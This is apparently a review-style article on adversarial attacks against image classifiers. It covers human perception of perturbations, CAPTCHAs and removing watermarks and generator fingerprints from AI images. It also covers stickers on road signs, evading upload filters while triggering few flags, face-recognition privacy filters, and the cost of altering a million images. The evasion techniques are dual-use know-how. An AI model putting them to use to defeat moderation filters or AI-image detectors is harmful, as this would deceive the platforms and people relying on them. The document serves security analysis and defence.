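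The perturbation budget was 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet, and the changes were plainly visible on inspection. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used much smaller budgets and let people look for as long as they wished. Participants saw two copies of one picture, such as a vase, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". When asked which copy looked more like a cat, they picked the one perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

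This result could reflect only a very faint preference, because people had to choose between two nearly identical pictures and even a slight bias would show up over enough trials. Nobody mistook the vase for a cat. The effects in both experiments were far smaller than the almost total loss of accuracy that an undefended ImageNet classifier suffers at 4/255. Still, the two studies show that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same changes. That fits the evidence on transfer between networks, if human vision is treated as a target that only slightly resembles the stand-in.

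### When the true label changes

Robust accuracy rests on the assumption that permitted changes never alter what the picture shows. If one does, the classifier is marked wrong for an answer a person might also give.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether people can still recognise CIFAR-10 images altered within a budget of 8/255. They showed people the altered images that had fooled their classifier, which has the highest robust accuracy on that dataset (73.7%). They estimated from the answers that human accuracy under the same attack would level off near 90%. They attribute the remaining 10% or so to invalid images, which no longer match their original labels.

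If people would have named every picture that did not fool the classifier, their overall accuracy of 90% means that they recognised roughly 62% of those that did. So most of the classifier's errors were real failures, but more than a third arguably were not, because people could not recognise those pictures either. The classifier would then be about 16 points less accurate than people, instead of the 26 points that separate it from a perfect score. The human test was small, so these estimates are rough. Unrecognisable pictures are probably less of a problem on ImageNet, where the pictures are larger and the usual budget is half as big.

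The paper also fits curves to predict how robustness would grow with larger networks and more training data. The curves level off near 90% too. The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, though a curve extended far beyond its data would be weak evidence on its own.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the converse error, in which a small change can make people see something different while the classifier's label stays the same. For example, a few added strokes may turn one handwritten digit into another. A classifier trained to ignore all changes up to a certain size will ignore those strokes too if they fall within that limit.

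An attacker who can change each pixel by up to half the brightness scale can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier that kept its label under every such change would have to give all pictures the same label. Smaller limits cause the same problem wherever two pictures with different labels have similar pixel values, as some handwritten digits do.

The researchers found altered digits that people labelled differently but that adversarially trained classifiers, including some with mathematical guarantees, labelled as before. The guarantees held in these cases, but the unchanged labels were wrong because people now saw a different digit. Training involved a trade-off, since making classifiers resist the usual kind of perturbation also made them worse at noticing real changes. Someone altering photographs therefore can't tell from a classifier's unchanged answer whether the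 picture has kept its meaning.

### Pictures on which robust classifiers and people part ways

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compared robust classifiers with people on generated pictures rather than altered photographs. The researchers used BigGAN, an image-generating network, to search for pictures that two robust classifiers would label differently.

For each search, they gave the two classifiers different targets, such as "lion" for one and "golden retriever" for the other. A program tried batches of 22 settings for the generator, kept the kinds of settings that raised both targets' probabilities, and repeated this for up to 500 rounds. Four robust classifiers make six pairs, and eight kinds of object make 56 ordered pairs of labels. They kept the three best pictures for each combination of classifier pair and label pair, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 =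 1,008 pictures.

Sixty people then judged 168 pictures each, choosing between the two target labels and rating their confidence. Ten people judged each picture. The table compares how well the four classifiers and the other participants predicted an individual's choices.

| Predictor | Agreement with an individual's choice |
|---|---|
| A classifier, on pictures made to divide it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
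| The same classifiers, on pictures made to divide other pairs | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on all pictures | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| Majority of the other participants | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The first row looks worse for the classifiers than it is. On each of those pictures, the two classifiers being compared gave opposite answers and the participant could choose only between those answers, so every choice agreed with exactly one classifier. The average over all four classifiers therefore had to be about 50%, however well any of them matched people. The experiment could still show whether one classifier matched people better than the others. In the researchers' simulation, a classifier with human-like boundaries reached about 86% even on pictures designed to make it disagree with the others, which would have pushed the others below 50%. None of the four stood out, and their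 scores stayed close to 50% even for pictures on which all ten people agreed.

The 17 other classifiers are a fairer test, because the researchers did not use them to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust classifiers were not measurably closer to people than less robust ones.

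None of these figures is a flip rate, because a generated picture has no original label that could change. Some of the pictures were also ambiguous, and participants could not answer "neither". Still, the experiment shows that people consistently label some pictures that robust classifiers get wrong, and that a search can find these pictures without access to gradients. They lie outside the small perturbation budgets that adversarial training covers, but an attack that generates pictures can search there.

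### CAPTCHAs as a natural experiment

Website operators have been trying for more than twenty years to make pictures that people can read but machines cannot. They use them in CAPTCHAs, puzzles that visitors must solve to show that they are human. Early CAPTCHAs displayed warped letters crossed by lines. Later ones asked visitors to pick out objects, such as traffic lights, in a grid of photographs.

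Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds then in use. People read warped text correctly 50% to 84% of the time, depending on the type, and took 9 to 15 seconds. Programs described in earlier research solved such text almost perfectly in under a second. The people and programs did not face identical puzzles, but the difference is large enough to leave little doubt that the programs read warped letters better.

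Software can also solve puzzles made from photographs. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, report solving all the picture puzzles they met from Google's widely used system, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier work. They also found that the system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to identify human users, which suggests that Google no longer trusted the pictures alone.

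A CAPTCHA has to meet a harder standard than an altered photograph, because a program can keep trying. A program that solves one puzzle in twenty has a 64% chance of getting through within twenty attempts. But the designer of a CAPTCHA can use any letters or pictures, whereas someone altering a photograph has to preserve that particular photograph.

*Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) tested people and vision-language models on distorted Chinese characters and overlapping English words. People could still read them, while the models failed badly. The paper attributes this to people's knowledge of how characters and words are built from parts, which lets them reassemble the pieces. But the models had not been trained on these distortions, and in the 2018 experiments a network trained on one type of damage outperformed people on it. A website that used such text as a puzzle would probably keep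 programs out only until someone trained a model to read it.

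## Do simple alterations work on services and detectors in use?

Researchers who test a classifier in the laboratory usually choose the network, the picture size and the threshold themselves. A service in use hides these settings, and an outsider may see only a yes or a no. The service may also resize and compress each upload, run several programs on it, or store earlier results. Perturbations calculated on one laboratory network often lose much of their effect on another, so laboratory flip rates may not carry over to such systems. In the few field tests, simple edits have changed the answers of some working systems, but most of the calculated stickers that researchers tried on commercial cars had no effect.

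### Cropping a watermarked picture

In July 2026 Meta previewed a tool that checks whether its own image generator, Muse Image, made a picture. The tool looks for Content Seal, an invisible watermark that Muse Image puts in every picture. According to GDN Online, Reuters tested the tool on 40 Muse Image pictures, and it verified all of them. Reuters then cropped the same pictures to about a third to a half of their original size, and the tool failed to verify 22 of them (55%).

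Meta had promised on its website that the tool could identify its pictures even after cropping. In reply to Reuters, Meta said that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive common edits, but that heavy cropping might remove it. Google and OpenAI have also warned that people can get past their detection tools by altering images.

With only 40 pictures, the true failure rate for such crops could be anywhere from about 40% to 69%. The tool may also miss some uncropped pictures, since one that missed 7% of them would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 40 right, as it did here. It is also unclear whether "size" means area or width. Cutting both width and height to a third would leave only a ninth of the picture. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* calls the pictures "lightly edited", but a crop that removes half of a picture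 or more may well remove whatever made it worth sharing.

Reading a watermark is a different task from classifying what a picture shows. A simple kind of watermark adds a faint secret pattern, raising some pixel values by one step and lowering the rest by one. To check for it, a program subtracts the average brightness, multiplies each pixel value by +1 or −1 according to the pattern, and adds up the results. The watermark contributes 1 for every pixel, or n in total. The picture itself has nothing to do with the pattern, so its contributions mostly cancel out and typically come to s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the pixel values. The watermark therefore stands out by a factor of

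n ÷ (s√n) = √n ÷ s

For a million pixel values with a standard deviation of 50, the factor is 20. Cropping away two-thirds of the picture lowers it only to 11.5, and the watermark would still be easy to detect. But without the crop's original position, the program may line up the pattern wrongly, and then the watermark's contributions cancel out too. A practical scheme has to search for the right position or repeat the pattern. Content Seal may work differently, but a crop can hide a watermark in this way even when most of its signal is still there.

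A classifier that labels objects can use any clue left in the crop, so the Reuters result is weak evidence of how often cropping would make it mislabel a dog. A watermark reader also fails differently from a classifier. When it finds no watermark, the picture may be a photograph, another company's generated picture, or one of Meta's with a damaged watermark.

Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great improvement over catching none. By the Reuters figures, Meta's tool would catch 90% of its pictures overall if people cropped no more than about 18% of them this heavily and left the rest alone (10 ÷ 55). People trying to deceive somebody would presumably crop more.

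### Removing a generator's fingerprint

Many generators don't add a watermark to their pictures, so researchers have looked for *fingerprints*, faint patterns that a generator leaves in its pictures unintentionally. A fingerprinting program measures some property of a picture, such as the strength of its fine detail, and a classifier uses the measurements to identify the generator.

In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) tested 14 published fingerprinting methods. They trained each one to tell apart 12 generators of 256×256-pixel face images, then altered images it had attributed correctly and measured how often it named a different generator. They call this flip rate the removal rate.

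Yao and Juarez compared attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker with full access could calculate perturbations on the fingerprinting program itself, or on an approximation of it where its gradients were unavailable. An attacker who knew only which 12 generators were on the list could train a stand-in for the program on pictures from those generators. An attacker who knew nothing could add slight noise, blur the picture, compress it, or shrink it a little and enlarge it again. They kept all these alterations faint, with a PSNR above 35 dB and an LPIPS below 0.05, which is less distortion than the smallest budget in *RAID* produced.

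The table shows five of the methods, with all figures in per cent. The last column gives the result for whichever of the four simple edits worked best.

| What the method examines | Accuracy, unaltered | Removed, full access | Removed, stand-in | Removed, best simple edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a ResNet-50 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 78.2 | 49.0 |
| Strength of patterns in small blocks | 94.9 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 81.2 |
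| How quickly fine detail fades | 79.0 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Noise left after subtracting a smoothed copy | 66.7 | 100.0 | 9.6 | 13.5 |
| Distance from real photographs, in pixel values | 63.8 | 91.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

With full access, the best attack removed more than 80% of fingerprints for 11 of the 14 methods. The paper's summary puts removal without access at over 50%, but that figure covers two kinds of attack. Perturbations calculated on a stand-in removed more than half of fingerprints for nine methods, and the best simple edit did so for six. Across all 14 methods, the best simple edit removed anywhere from 1% to 99%, so an average is a poor guide to any one method.

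Some of these averages cover runs with very different results. Yao and Juarez repeated everything five times, retraining the programs each time. For the ResNet-50 method, the best simple edit removed 49% of fingerprints on average, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points. The edit probably removed nearly every fingerprint in some runs and hardly any in others.

The two methods at the bottom of the table resisted all attackers without full access, but they identified the right generator for only about two-thirds of unaltered pictures. Yao and Juarez suggest that the last method is resistant because it measures distances in pixel values, which the budget limits directly. That can't be the whole reason, since an attacker with full access and the same budget succeeded 91% of the time. More likely, perturbations calculated on the stand-in changed the pictures in directions that don't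 affect this method's results.

It was harder to make a picture look like the work of one particular generator, for instance to blame a company for something it didn't produce. This worked at least 97% of the time against four methods with full access, but never more than 26% of the time with a stand-in.

These results don't show that the altered faces would pass for photographs. Removal counted as a success whenever the fingerprinting program named the wrong generator, and a different program might still have recognised the picture as generated. The headline of the University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack, study finds* blurs the distinction between identifying a generator and detecting a generated image. The article also says the strongest attackers know the inner workings of the image generator, but in the paper they know those of the fingerprinting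 program.

The study also tested methods from research papers, retrained in a laboratory, rather than a detector that a company runs. A company could train its detector on compressed and resized pictures, which might remove much of the weakness to simple edits. *SPRINT* (2025) proposes another defence, which is to identify the generator by reconstructing secretly chosen pixels, so that an attacker can't copy the whole test and practise on it.

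### Stickers on road signs

Tests on cars are closer to everyday use because researchers can buy or rent the finished product. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. It reported that printed signs consistently fooled a car's perception system in real driving conditions.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked how far such results extend by testing four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling US brands. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, which gave five functions to attack. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to stop a program from detecting a sign. They calculated each attack on two stand-ins, which made 30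 combinations of function, attack and stand-in, and drove past the sign three times for each.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign function, worked all three times. Overall, 6.67% of the attempts succeeded, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer to unfamiliar networks. Part of this difference comes from how success was counted, because the original papers mostly counted individual video frames and Wang and colleagues counted whole drives.

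The original success rates didn't predict which attacks would work on the cars. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed every time, while the two successful combinations used attacks with reported rates of 18.9% and 46.1%. Three successes in three drives is a small sample, though. An attack that worked only 40% of the time would succeed in all three drives about 6% of the time.

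Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is one reason for the low success rate. They showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If it works with probability p in each of k separate moments, and the moments are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

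p^k

The tests began about 50 metres from the sign at 5 mph, so the approach took about 22 seconds. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of one-second intervals would hide it for the whole approach only 10% of the time. At 25 mph the approach would take between four and five seconds, and the same attack would succeed roughly 65% of the time. The slow test speed, which the researchers chose for safety, may therefore have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

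Hiding a sign is harder when the car remembers signs it has already detected. When Wang and colleagues allowed for this memory, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the network. Memory makes it easier to get a car to register a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. If the false sign had a 10% chance of being detected in each of 22 seconds, it would register 90% of the time.

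But memory doesn't explain which cars resisted. The one car that didn't remember signs withstood all six stop-sign attacks, while the car that two attacks fooled did remember them. The contrast is more likely due to differences between the cars' networks and the stand-ins.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested one model each from four of them. The results show that success on one car is poor evidence of success on another. They concern calculated stickers, so they don't show how the same cars would handle faded, dirty or partly covered signs.

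### What people evading filters do

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) audited commercial moderation services and found that simple alterations changed some of their decisions while preserving much of the image's structure.

People who want to evade filters may use simple alterations or calculated ones. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no cases that they could trace to calculated perturbations.

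They then obtained data from a security company whose software uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the software could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. The researchers examined the phishing pages among these and found that most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks known for decades. The project's website, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

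This is good evidence that simple tricks still cause trouble for working detectors, but weaker evidence that nobody uses calculated perturbations. The researchers looked at pages near the detector's threshold, but a strong perturbation could push a page well past it, and the detector would then accept the page without human review. A faint perturbation would also be hard to spot by eye. The researchers acknowledge the problem. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they write, "We cannot prove it (yet)". The data are also four years old and come from web pages, not photographs.

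The same study's description of Facebook's spam detection suggests why attackers may not want to calculate their alterations. The system has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of slightly different versions to see which gets through. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system's response also takes time and combines several layers, so a spammer whose post disappears can't easily tell which change made the difference, whereas the search methods that worked well on laboratory classifiers need a clear answer to every try. Apruzzese and colleagues add that attackers may get no usable feedback at all, and may not even know that machine learning is involved.

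Attackers can also use skill instead of calculation. In a 2021 contest, teams altered phishing pages to get them past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing and how people detect it. Among the leading teams, the third-placed team submitted its solutions first and the winner submitted last, so the method that used the fewest queries took the most time. An attacker in a hurry may prefer the quicker method, even though it needs more queries.

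### Filters against face recognition

People can also alter pictures of themselves with privacy filters, which change a portrait so that friends recognise the person but face-recognition software does not. The best known, Fawkes, had nearly a million downloads shortly after its release, according to *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026).

Face-recognition software usually has no fixed list of labels. It converts each face into a list of numbers and compares the lists from two pictures. If a and b are the lists, a common measure is

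distance = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where a · b multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Below some threshold, the software treats the two faces as the same person.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and an unaltered portrait gives the list (1, 0). A filter that changes the list to (0.6, 0.8) produces a distance of 0.4, so the software still makes the match. Changing it to (0, 1) produces a distance of 1, and the match fails. AuraMask aims for a right angle between the original and altered arrows, as in this second case. Earlier filters kept pushing the arrow towards the opposite direction, which could add visible changes to the picture for no benefit.

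Few people regularly use these filters, despite the early interest in Fawkes. Lagogiannis and colleagues say one reason is that the alterations are often visible and spoil how people want to look. They cite earlier research in which people disliked even filters whose changes were imperceptible by the usual scores. AuraMask instead produces 40 filters modelled on the popular one-click looks of photo-sharing apps, so the change is easy to see but is one that people might choose anyway.

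AuraMask trains a neural network to reproduce the chosen look while moving the numbers that face-recognition software uses to represent the face away from those of the original. Once trained, the network alters a new photograph in a single pass, without access to any face-recognition software. In an online study with 630 participants, people found these filters significantly more acceptable than earlier ones. Against open-source recognisers, the filters did about as well as the earlier tool LowKey and better than Fawkes. These tests don't establish how well AuraMask would work against a commercial or police system.

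A filter that works today may not protect a photograph for long. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that a published photo stays fixed while recognisers improve, so a company can store it and run newer software on it years later. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, make the same point about protective alterations in general. The owner can't adjust the alteration after releasing the picture, while whoever collects the picture can compress it, try to clean it, or retrain the software on filtered examples. Zhang and colleagues find that researchers have mostly tested such protections against opponents who don't adapt, and that there is little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks.

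A person hiding from face recognition has to succeed with every picture, whereas someone trying to get a picture past an upload filter can keep altering it until one version gets through. If each of 20 photos online has a 90% chance of defeating the software, and the chances are independent, all 20 will defeat it only 12% of the time. A single unaltered photo posted by a friend may be enough for a match. AuraMask's developers assume the software compares one altered picture with one unaltered one, such as a profile picture with a snapshot taken in the street, so their results don't cover a collection that already includes an unaltered photo under the person's name.

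Lagogiannis and colleagues accept that defences like theirs lead to an arms race. They argue that such a filter can still be worthwhile if it obstructs or delays recognition, even if it can't protect a photo permanently. Temporary protection may be enough for someone who wants to avoid identification at an event next week, but it is much less useful to someone whose photos will still be online in ten years.

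## What does altering images by the million cost?

Altering a large collection of images takes computing time and queries to the classifier. The alteration fails on some images and lowers the quality of all of them. Reducing the computing, the queries, the failures or the loss of quality usually increases one of the others. Researchers have measured query counts and failure rates, and companies publish their prices per query. Computing times and staff costs are estimates that depend on the hardware, the network and rates of pay.

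Blind edits take very little computation. Inverting the colours of a picture 224 pixels square takes one subtraction for each of its 150,528 values, so a computer spends most of its time opening and saving the files. But finding out which edits worked requires querying the classifier at least once per picture. A million queries to Amazon's image-recognition service cost $1,000 at the base rate in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*. If the edit has a flip rate of 10%, those queries would identify the 100,000 pictures on which it worked.

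### Computing

A calculated perturbation takes far more arithmetic. A network about the size of ResNet-50 needs roughly 8.2 billion additions and multiplications to classify one picture, which is called a forward pass. Computing the gradients takes a backward pass, and a common allowance for that is twice as much again. For 100 steps of PGD, the repeated gradient method, each picture then needs

100 × (8.2 + 16.4) billion ≈ 2.5 trillion operations

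Altering a million pictures takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 6.8 hours. If renting the processor cost $10 an hour, for illustration, the whole job would cost less than $70.

The allowance for the backward pass is probably too high, because it comes from training, which needs gradients for the network's weights as well as for the pixels. An attacker needs only the pixel gradients, which could bring the total down to about 4.6 hours. The assumed speed affects the total more, because software often keeps a processor busy only part of the time.

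The next table applies the same assumptions to other methods. The search in the fourth row resembles the one in *STROKE* (2026), which tries strokes that cover small parts of an image and needs one forward pass per try.

| Method | Work per picture | Time for a million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Filter network, already trained | 1 forward pass | 82 seconds |
| FGSM | 1 forward and backward pass | 4 minutes |
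| PGD, 100 steps | 100 forward and backward passes | 6.8 hours |
| Search over 1,000 masks | 1,000 forward passes | 23 hours |
| PGD, 100 steps, averaged over 30 random edits | 3,000 forward and backward passes | 8.5 days |

All these times apply only if the attacker has a copy of the target or a stand-in for it. They don't account for perturbations that work on the stand-in but fail on the target.

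### Why searching by query takes so many tries

One backward pass shows which way to change each of the 150,528 pixel values. A query that returns only a label shows at most whether the label changed, so finding the right direction for every value, with one query per value, would take about 150,000 queries.

Searches need far fewer queries because they change whole blocks of pixels together and don't have to get the direction of every change right. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, cite earlier work in which knowing whether to raise or lower the 20% to 30% of pixel values with the largest gradients was enough to fool classifiers more than 70% of the time.

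Scores make a search easier because they show progress before the label changes. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, relies on them. It starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide that use the full budget. It then recolours a randomly placed square, keeps the change if it narrows the correct label's lead, and tries again with squares that gradually shrink. Squares suit the small filters in convolutional networks, which respond to neighbouring pixels together. Changing the same number of scattered pixels instead raised the average number of queries for ResNet-50 from 73 to 339.

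HopSkipJump uses only the labels the classifier returns. It starts from a version of the picture so noisy that the classifier already gets it wrong, and moves it back towards the original until the label is about to change. It then makes small random changes around that point to work out how the boundary between labels slopes, and uses this to get closer to the original. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) measured how many queries HopSkipJump needed on ImageNet. It also tested RayS, which changes every pixel value by the same amount and searches for the best choice of which values to raise and which to lower.

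Newer methods need fewer queries. Liu and colleagues use the picture's mix of coarse and fine detail to choose a better starting pattern. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, replace some queries with computation. Their program, RIBA, trains a tiny network on its earlier tries, and the network predicts which perturbation will work best next.

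| Search | Answer it uses | Classifier | Budget | Median queries | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack (2019) | Scores | ResNet-50 | 13/255 | 11 | 73 |
| Square Attack, rerun in 2026 | Scores | ViT-B/16 | 13/255 | 102 | 204 |
| RIBA (2026) | Scores | ViT-B/16 | 13/255 | 79 | 311 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 3,591 | not given |
| RayS | Label | ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 328 | not given |
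| Liu and colleagues (2026) | Label | ResNet-50 | 13/255 | 39 | 180 |

HopSkipJump needs many queries partly because it is allowed to change the image less. In *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), half the pictures needed a change of no more than 14.5 steps out of 255 after 1,000 queries, 4.3 after 5,000 and 1.8 after 20,000. Attacks can also use fewer queries by drawing on knowledge from other models. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes methods that learn likely perturbations on a stand-in model and use the target's answers only to adjust them.

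### Hard pictures make up most of the bill

The total number of queries needed to alter a million pictures depends on the average per picture, which can be much higher than the typical (median) number. When Krone and colleagues ran Square Attack on Inception-v3, a convolutional network, the median was 31 queries and the average was 221. The hardest 5% of pictures averaged 2,779 queries and accounted for 63% of the total.

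Published averages usually leave out failures, which use up every query the experimenter allows. If a share s of pictures succeed after a queries on average, and the limit is L, the average over all pictures is

s × a + (1 − s) × L

The table applies this to Liu and colleagues' results on ResNet-50. The prices hold only if fooling a commercial service takes as many queries as fooling ResNet-50 did and the attacker sends them all within a month.

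| Limit per picture | Labels changed | Queries for a million pictures | Price at AWS rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39.5% | 20 million | $13,000 |
| 100 | 66.0% | 54 million | $27,000 |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 153 million | $52,000 |
| 3,000 | 100% | 180 million | $58,000 |

Liu and colleagues report needing only 10 to 20 queries on four commercial labelling services. Those counts exclude failed attacks, and some tests allowed changes as large as 26/255.

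Adversarial training greatly increases the number of queries an attack needs. Krone and colleagues tried RIBA on a robust CIFAR-10 classifier made by the developers of RobustBench's top-ranked model. RIBA changed the label of 18 out of 100 pictures, after 1,117 queries on average, and reached its limit of 10,000 queries on each of the rest. Including the failed attempts, that is about 46,700 queries per success, compared with 107 for an ordinary ResNet-18.

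An attacker can save queries by giving up on each picture sooner, unless they need a particular picture to fool the classifier. Half of the 18 successes came within 414 queries, so a limit of 414 per picture would have used at most 4,600 queries per success.

### What a billion queries cost

Altering a million images at 1,000 queries each takes a billion queries. AWS charges less per query at high volumes. In July 2026, its rate for detecting labels or unsuitable content was $1 per thousand images for the first million in a month, 80 cents for the next 4 million, 60 cents for the next 30 million and 25 cents after that. A billion queries would therefore cost about $263,000 in one month, or about $411,000 if spread evenly over a year, because more of them would fall in the expensive tiers.

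Prices also vary over time and between services. Under the older rates in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%* (2021), a billion queries in a month would have cost $422,000. Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* covers a different kind of service, which matches photographs to a shop's products, and lists $4.50 per thousand images, falling to $1.80 per thousand above 5 million. The list gives the lower rate only up to 20 million images, but if that rate continued to apply, a billion queries would cost about $1.8 million.

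These prices have little to do with the cost of computation. If the service runs a network the size of ResNet-50, a billion forward passes take 23 hours of processor time, the same as the search over 1,000 masks.

An attacker can also save money by accepting more damage to the pictures. At AWS rates, running HopSkipJump on a million pictures costs $263,000 with 1,000 queries per picture, $1.3 million with 5,000 and $5 million with 20,000. The median change is 14.5 steps with 1,000 queries, 4.3 with 5,000 and 1.8 with 20,000.

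### Queries that raise an alarm

Upload filters on social networks don't charge by the query. A user who uploads an acceptable picture pays nothing, while one whose picture is blocked may get a warning or lose the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count flagged queries, those that the filter classifies as bad, separately:

cost = total queries × ordinary cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag

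By this measure, existing searches are expensive. The filter would have flagged 1,789 of HopSkipJump's 3,591 queries and 244 of RayS's 328.

A search can trigger fewer flags by making more queries. Suppose the boundary between "acceptable" and "bad" lies somewhere among 1,000 positions on a line from a heavily altered picture to the original. Halving the range each time finds the boundary in about ten queries, around half of them flagged. Moving from the altered end one position at a time may take 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Moving in strides of 32 positions, and then one at a time within the last stride, takes at most about 64 queries, two of them flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking.

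They tested the idea on a commercial detector of nudity and sexual content, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had labelled as unsuitable. Ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to bring the median change down to 32/255. The version designed to avoid flags needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. That is 86 more queries but 93 fewer flags, so by the formula this version costs less overall even if a flag costs only about as much as an ordinary query. The changes were noticeable but left the content recognisable.

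The detector charged the same for every query, so the experiment counted flags but did not measure the penalty for them. Debenedetti and colleagues base what they call an educated guess on Meta's published policy of restricting an account for a day after seven violations. At that rate, 79 flags would use up about 12 accounts for a single picture. A million pictures would produce 79 million flags, enough to restrict 11 million accounts, and half the pictures would still need a change larger than 32/255. A determined person might accept the restrictions for one picture but would be unlikely to accept them for a million.

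*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts such searches to any chosen ratio between the two costs, so they reduce the total cost, not just the number of flags.

### Getting a whole collection through

A 99% success rate per picture can still leave a large chance of failure when every picture in a collection has to succeed, as when someone is hiding from face recognition. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all n pictures succeed is pⁿ, where p is the success rate for each. For 100 pictures, this is 37% at a success rate of 99% and only 0.003% at 90%. A 95% chance that all 100 succeed requires a rate of 99.95% per picture. At a rate of 99%, about 10,000 out of a million pictures will fail.

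Tests are usually too small to establish success rates that high. Liu and colleagues' search succeeded on all 200 pictures at its higher limits, but a method that fails 1.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. On a million pictures, that method would fail about 15,000 times.

Real outcomes aren't independent. Suppose an alteration fools nine classifiers in ten on every picture and the tenth on 90% of pictures, and the attacker doesn't know which kind the target is. The average success rate is still 99%, but the chance that all 100 pictures succeed is now about 90%. The attacker also risks a much worse result, because a million pictures would produce either no failures or about 100,000. An update to the classifier could similarly stop the alteration from working on thousands of pictures at once.

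Differences between the pictures have the opposite effect. If alteration always works on 99 pictures in a collection and never works on the last one, the average success rate is 99% but the chance of complete success is zero. This matters for searches over shifts and rotations, because about four in ten correctly labelled ImageNet pictures survived Engstrom and colleagues' full grid. Ten correctly labelled pictures chosen at random would all be vulnerable only about 0.5% of the time.

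An attacker who can see the classifier's outputs can retry the images that failed to fool it, so a less reliable method requires more queries. Without those outputs, the attacker can't tell which images to retry.

### What the defender pays

An operator has to check every upload, altered or not. CoStar, a property-listings company, processes more than 150,000 uploaded images a day, according to AWS's *content moderation* page. At list prices, checking 4.5 million images a month costs about $3,800. Checking ten slightly shifted copies of each image and taking a majority vote, as in one of Engstrom and colleagues' defences, would cost about $24,700.

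An operator that runs its own network could pay much less for repeated checks. Randomised smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies of each picture would take 4.5 billion forward passes a month, which is about 103 hours of processor time under the earlier assumptions.

Retraining can also be cheap. AWS charges $1 an hour to train a custom model and says 90% of models need less than 24 hours, so the fee is usually under $24. Adversarial training with three PGD steps takes about four times as much computation, so if AWS offered it, the fee would usually still be under $100. Running a custom model costs $4 an hour. In AWS's example, one model handles about 10,000 images an hour, and at that rate CoStar's volume would cost about $1,800 a month. These fees don't cover the staff who notice a new trick and label examples of it.

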